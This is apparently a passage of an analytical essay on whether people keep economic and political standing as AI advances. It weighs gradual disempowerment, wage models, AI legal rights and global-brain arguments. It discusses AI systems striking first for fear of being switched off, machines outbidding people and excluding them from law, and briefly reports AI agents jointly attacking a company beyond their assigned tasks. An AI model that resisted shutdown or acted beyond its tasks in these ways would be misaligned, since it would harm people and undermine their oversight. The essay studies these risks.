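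In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the society in this story slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real societies also push back. People join movements, governments change course, and countries adopt a technology at different speeds. Expectations can also cause events. For example, a bank can fail because customers who fear its failure withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that major conflict could break out before very advanced AI arrives, simply because people expect it. He calls this a "social singularity".

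This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but conflict could also speed it up. A government that feared riots might automate its police sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become less effective as states use AI to predict and stop protests. It is also hard to know when to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If the assistants shape most of what those teams produce, human influence could shrink while employment still looks healthy.

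### What trade would pay

People might keep a place by selling their work even if machines did everything better. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 why trade can benefit both sides when one of them is worse at everything. Suppose there are only two products, A and B:

| | Units of A in an hour | Units of B in an hour | Units of A given up to make one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 100 | 50 | 2 |
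| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each unit of B, the person gives up less A than the computer does, so she has a comparative advantage in B even though the computer makes 50 times as much of it. Output is highest if she makes B, because that frees a little computing time for A.

But an hour of computing costs $5, so a computer can make a unit of B for $0.10. Nobody will pay her more than that per unit, and she makes one unit an hour, so she can earn at most $0.10 an hour. For her to earn $15 an hour, computing would have to cost $750 an hour. A reply to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says "Comparative advantage alone doesn’t mean you get to eat" and notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which are still used, mainly in entertainment, though there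 are far fewer of them than before the car.

Ten cents an hour isn't necessarily a disaster, however. If the person used to live on the one unit of B she made each hour, her wage still buys that much B. Or it buys two units of A, while without trade she could have made only one in an hour. She becomes poorer only if something she needs, such as food or rent, hasn't become cheaper along with A and B.

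This helps explain why economists disagree. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, concludes that average wages would stay above their level before AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do all human work with a finite amount of computing. In his model, a person eventually earns at most what it would cost to have computers do her work. All work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, is eventually automated. Some other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay with people because automating it isn't worth the computing. Fortune (2026) presented this as a reason most jobs might survive, but the surviving jobs can't pay much, because employers would automate any job whose wage rose above the cost of the computing.

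Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, also finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. By that measure, today's computers match between a thousand and a million brains. In the very long run, computers might reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second, and eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

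Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of wages falling too low to live on at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are one researcher's guesses, but the reasoning behind them is clear. Output depends on land as well as on workers and machines:

Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, T the level of technology, L the number of workers (people and AI systems), K the stock of buildings and machines, and W the amount of land. The exponents show how much output depends on each. Suppose c is 0.1, and L and K both grow a millionfold while the land and technology stay the same. The wage then falls to 1,000,000⁻⁰·¹, or about a quarter, of what it was. Technology would have to become about four times as productive to prevent that fall.

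Epoch AI expects that better technology could keep wages up for many years, and it might well do so. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In earlier centuries, when wages fell below what people needed to survive, workers starved, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. With AI systems that can run on less than people need, wages could stay below that level.

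Restrepo's model doesn't include a fixed supply of land, and computing in it grows without limit. Roughly speaking, people in his economy could always ignore the machines and go on producing for one another as before. They couldn't do that if machines had outbid them for farmland. Whether people keep a place therefore depends mainly on whether land and energy become scarce faster than technology makes better use of them.

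Rising wages in the early years wouldn't show that people will keep a place in the long run. The economist Noah Smith points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new human tasks have so far appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. But *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models a case in which automation raises wages at first, because people are still scarce in the remaining tasks. Wages then collapse before machines can do everything, and wage data from just before the collapse would give no sign of it.

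Owning capital would protect people better than working. A person who needs $20 a day, or $7,300 a year, could live on the return from $146,000 invested at 5%, whatever happened to her wage. Most people own much less than that, so they would need transfers. People who own enough would still need someone to enforce their claim to it.

### Rights for AI systems, and one law for everybody

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI systems legal rights could make people safer. In their account, an AI system with its own goals might fear that people will switch it off or alter it, and people might fear that it will attack them, so each side has a reason to strike first.

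A made-up example shows how rights could help. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each side. A side that attacks while the other keeps the peace gets 12, and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose AI systems can own property and make contracts that courts enforce, and the resulting trade is worth another 5 to each side while peace lasts. Peace is now worth 15, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each must still trust the other to keep the peace, because attacking remains the better choice against an attacker.

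Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems the rights to own property and trade would do more for peace than giving them only a right not to be switched off. People would gain nothing from that right and could easily revoke it, but they would profit from trade and so have a reason to protect the rights that allow it.

The argument becomes weaker as people have less to sell. If AI systems come to value human work at ten cents an hour, trade might add 0.01 to the value of peace instead of 5, and attacking would again be the better choice. Giving AI systems rights could even cause this, since a system that is allowed to keep its earnings can buy its own land and machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company for AI agents called an "A-corp". It responds to the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment by arguing that the profits of automation have to go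 somewhere, that governments can redistribute them to people who lose their jobs, and that people will still vote and regulate AI. That reply assumes that votes would still influence the state when it no longer needed the voters, which Kulveit and colleagues deny.

The economist Robin Hanson puts more trust in ordinary property law. He compares people in a world of far more capable machines to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she needs the locals to obey the law and respect her savings, but they don't have to share her values. Hanson expects AI systems to need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covers people's property, taking that property would damage legal protections the AI systems also rely on.

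Property rights might not protect people in the long run. Many societies have protected property among citizens while taking it from colonised or enslaved people, and the line between people and machines would be easy to draw. AI systems could keep property law for themselves and exclude humans from it. That would be riskier for them if ownership were thoroughly mixed, with people, companies and AI systems holding shares in the same firms.

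Even perfect law wouldn't preserve people's relative position. Suppose people own half of all capital and AI systems own the other half, and all of it earns 5% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend enough that their capital grows by only 2% a year. After a century, people are about seven times as rich, but their share of capital has fallen from 50% to about 5%. England's landed aristocracy declined in a similar but milder way. Many families kept their estates through the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others, and political power gradually followed.

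### Coexistence without much trade

The British scientist James Lovelock, best known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to regulate the Earth, was more hopeful. In *Novacene* (2019), he expected electronic beings that would think about 10,000 times faster than people and regard us much as we regard plants. He didn't expect them to destroy us, because they would need the Earth to stay cool and living things help to cool it. Machines and people would therefore share an interest in keeping the biosphere healthy.

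Lovelock's argument again makes people's safety depend on what the machines need, but they would need forests and ocean life, which survived without people for a very long time. Very capable machines might also find other ways to stay cool, such as putting mirrors in space, or move somewhere colder. The argument gives them a reason to preserve a living planet, which would be good for people, but no particular reason to preserve human ways of life.

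Another hopeful comparison comes from ecology. Many species of plankton live together in the same water on a few nutrients, although simple theory predicts that the best competitor should displace the others. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton in 1961 and suggested that conditions change before any species can displace the rest. If a species' numbers fall by 10% a week relative to a rival's, then after half a year the ratio between them is about 6% of what it was, but it recovers if the next season favours the species just as strongly. Similarly, many kinds of AI system might share the world's chips and electricity without any one of them taking over, much as in Krueger's ecosystem.

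People are harder to fit into the comparison. Coexistence among AI systems doesn't imply coexistence with people, just as a forest can have many kinds of tree and no bears. Hutchinson's explanation also requires each species to have a season that favours it. Disasters that disable electronics would favour people, but we can't count on one happening every few years. People might still survive in a niche, using resources that machines don't use, but they would keep it only as long as the machines didn't expand into it.

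Mitchell Porter, who writes about AI, would rather design a friendly collective than hope for one. He thinks AI companies could already set a large group of agents to work on a superintelligence that is friendly to people. As a small test, he asked Gemini 2.5 what the goals of such a system should be. It first explained why the question was difficult, then wrote a mission statement after some coaxing. Porter wants outsiders to publish ideas that the companies could adopt, and he wants research on the safety of groups of agents as well as single agents.

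That research seems valuable, but writing a mission statement for a collective is easier than getting the collective to follow it. The agents on the July message board each had a task from OpenAI, and together they attacked a company that none of those tasks mentioned. A collective might also start out friendly and change as new members replaced old ones. People could rely on its friendliness only if they had ways to check the whole group repeatedly, even after people had become too weak to correct it.

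### If people are already inside

The philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether there will be an outside at all. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues as follows:

1. AI systems become "hyperintelligent". This includes systems that outdo people in everything, but also "savants" such as today's chatbots, which outdo people in some ways and fail badly in others.
2. At least one such system becomes a global brain, which spreads across the internet, works with the leading apps and search engines, and adapts as a whole in ways that its parts don't explain in any obvious way.
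3. People become nodes in it, exchanging information with it in both directions.
4. They are therefore parts of a global brain.

A humidity sensor only sends data, so it is a one-way node. Someone scrolling through social media is a two-way node, even without a brain implant, because the platform learns from what she does and changes what she sees, which affects what she does next. Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. She is unsure about the second, partly because governments may run secret systems that outsiders can't study, but in January 2025 she expected it to become true within five to ten years.

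People could be part of the network and still be treated badly. Schneider compares them to cells, which lose much of their independence when they form an organism. She worries that people will come to rely on chatbots that make things up, flatter them and learn how to manipulate them, and that they will lose control of their own decisions so gradually that they won't object. A company or government might keep the global brain "leashed in", or the brain might develop goals of its own. Keeping it under control wouldn't necessarily help the people on the network, because a dictator could be the one controlling it.

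The argument requires very little for someone to count as part of something. A newspaper learns from its readers' letters and changes what they read next, but few people would call the readers parts of a brain. Schneider could answer that a newspaper is neither intelligent nor nearly as responsive, but then her argument would depend mostly on the second premise, which she can't confirm. She also admits that even experts may be unable to tell where such a network begins and ends, which would make it hard to find out whether a particular person was in it.

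As in Haff's technosphere, the café owner can be part of the network and still have no influence over it. She could also become unnecessary to it. Platforms study their users because users bring in money, but a network that maintained itself might have no use for information about her.

### Ownership, motives and speed

These answers differ partly because they assume different worlds.

| Answer | Who owns the machines | What AI systems are like | How fast things change |
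|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Firms and states that no longer need most people, or AI systems themselves | They may be perfectly obedient | Gradually, with no single moment of takeover |
| Trade | People need capital or transfers to live well | They buy whatever costs least | Technology has to stay ahead of scarcity |
| Shared law | People keep what they already own | They gain more from peace than from attack | Law has to be in place before people are weak |
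| Coexistence | Ownership matters little | They need living things, or care about people | People need time to build in friendly goals |
| Global brain | Companies or governments, at least at first | They may develop their own goals | It may have begun already |

Broad ownership would improve people's prospects under most of these assumptions. It would replace lost wages, give people property for the law to protect, and leave governments with citizens who have income to tax. But most people would have to be owners. If a thousand families owned every machine, human beings would still control the economy, but the café owner would be no better off than if AI systems controlled it. Owners would also need some real control. A shareholder who can't understand what her company's AI managers are doing may receive dividends only as long as it suits those managers to pay them.

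A policy that helps people if AI systems have goals of their own could harm them if the systems simply do what their owners ask. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose might keep the peace with systems that have their own goals. Obedient systems would be peaceful without those rights unless their owners directed otherwise, so giving them property would transfer wealth away from people for nothing. Obedience wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, though, because owners could still use the systems to replace everyone else. People may have to choose a policy before they know which kind of system they have.

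The speed of these changes affects how much people could do about them. Suppose labour's share of income halves three times, from 60% to 7.5%. If each halving takes five years, workers have 15 years, or three or four elections, to turn their remaining leverage into company shares, taxes or legal guarantees. If each takes 40 years, they have 120 years, but labour's share would fall by only about one percentage point in the first year, and few voters would notice.
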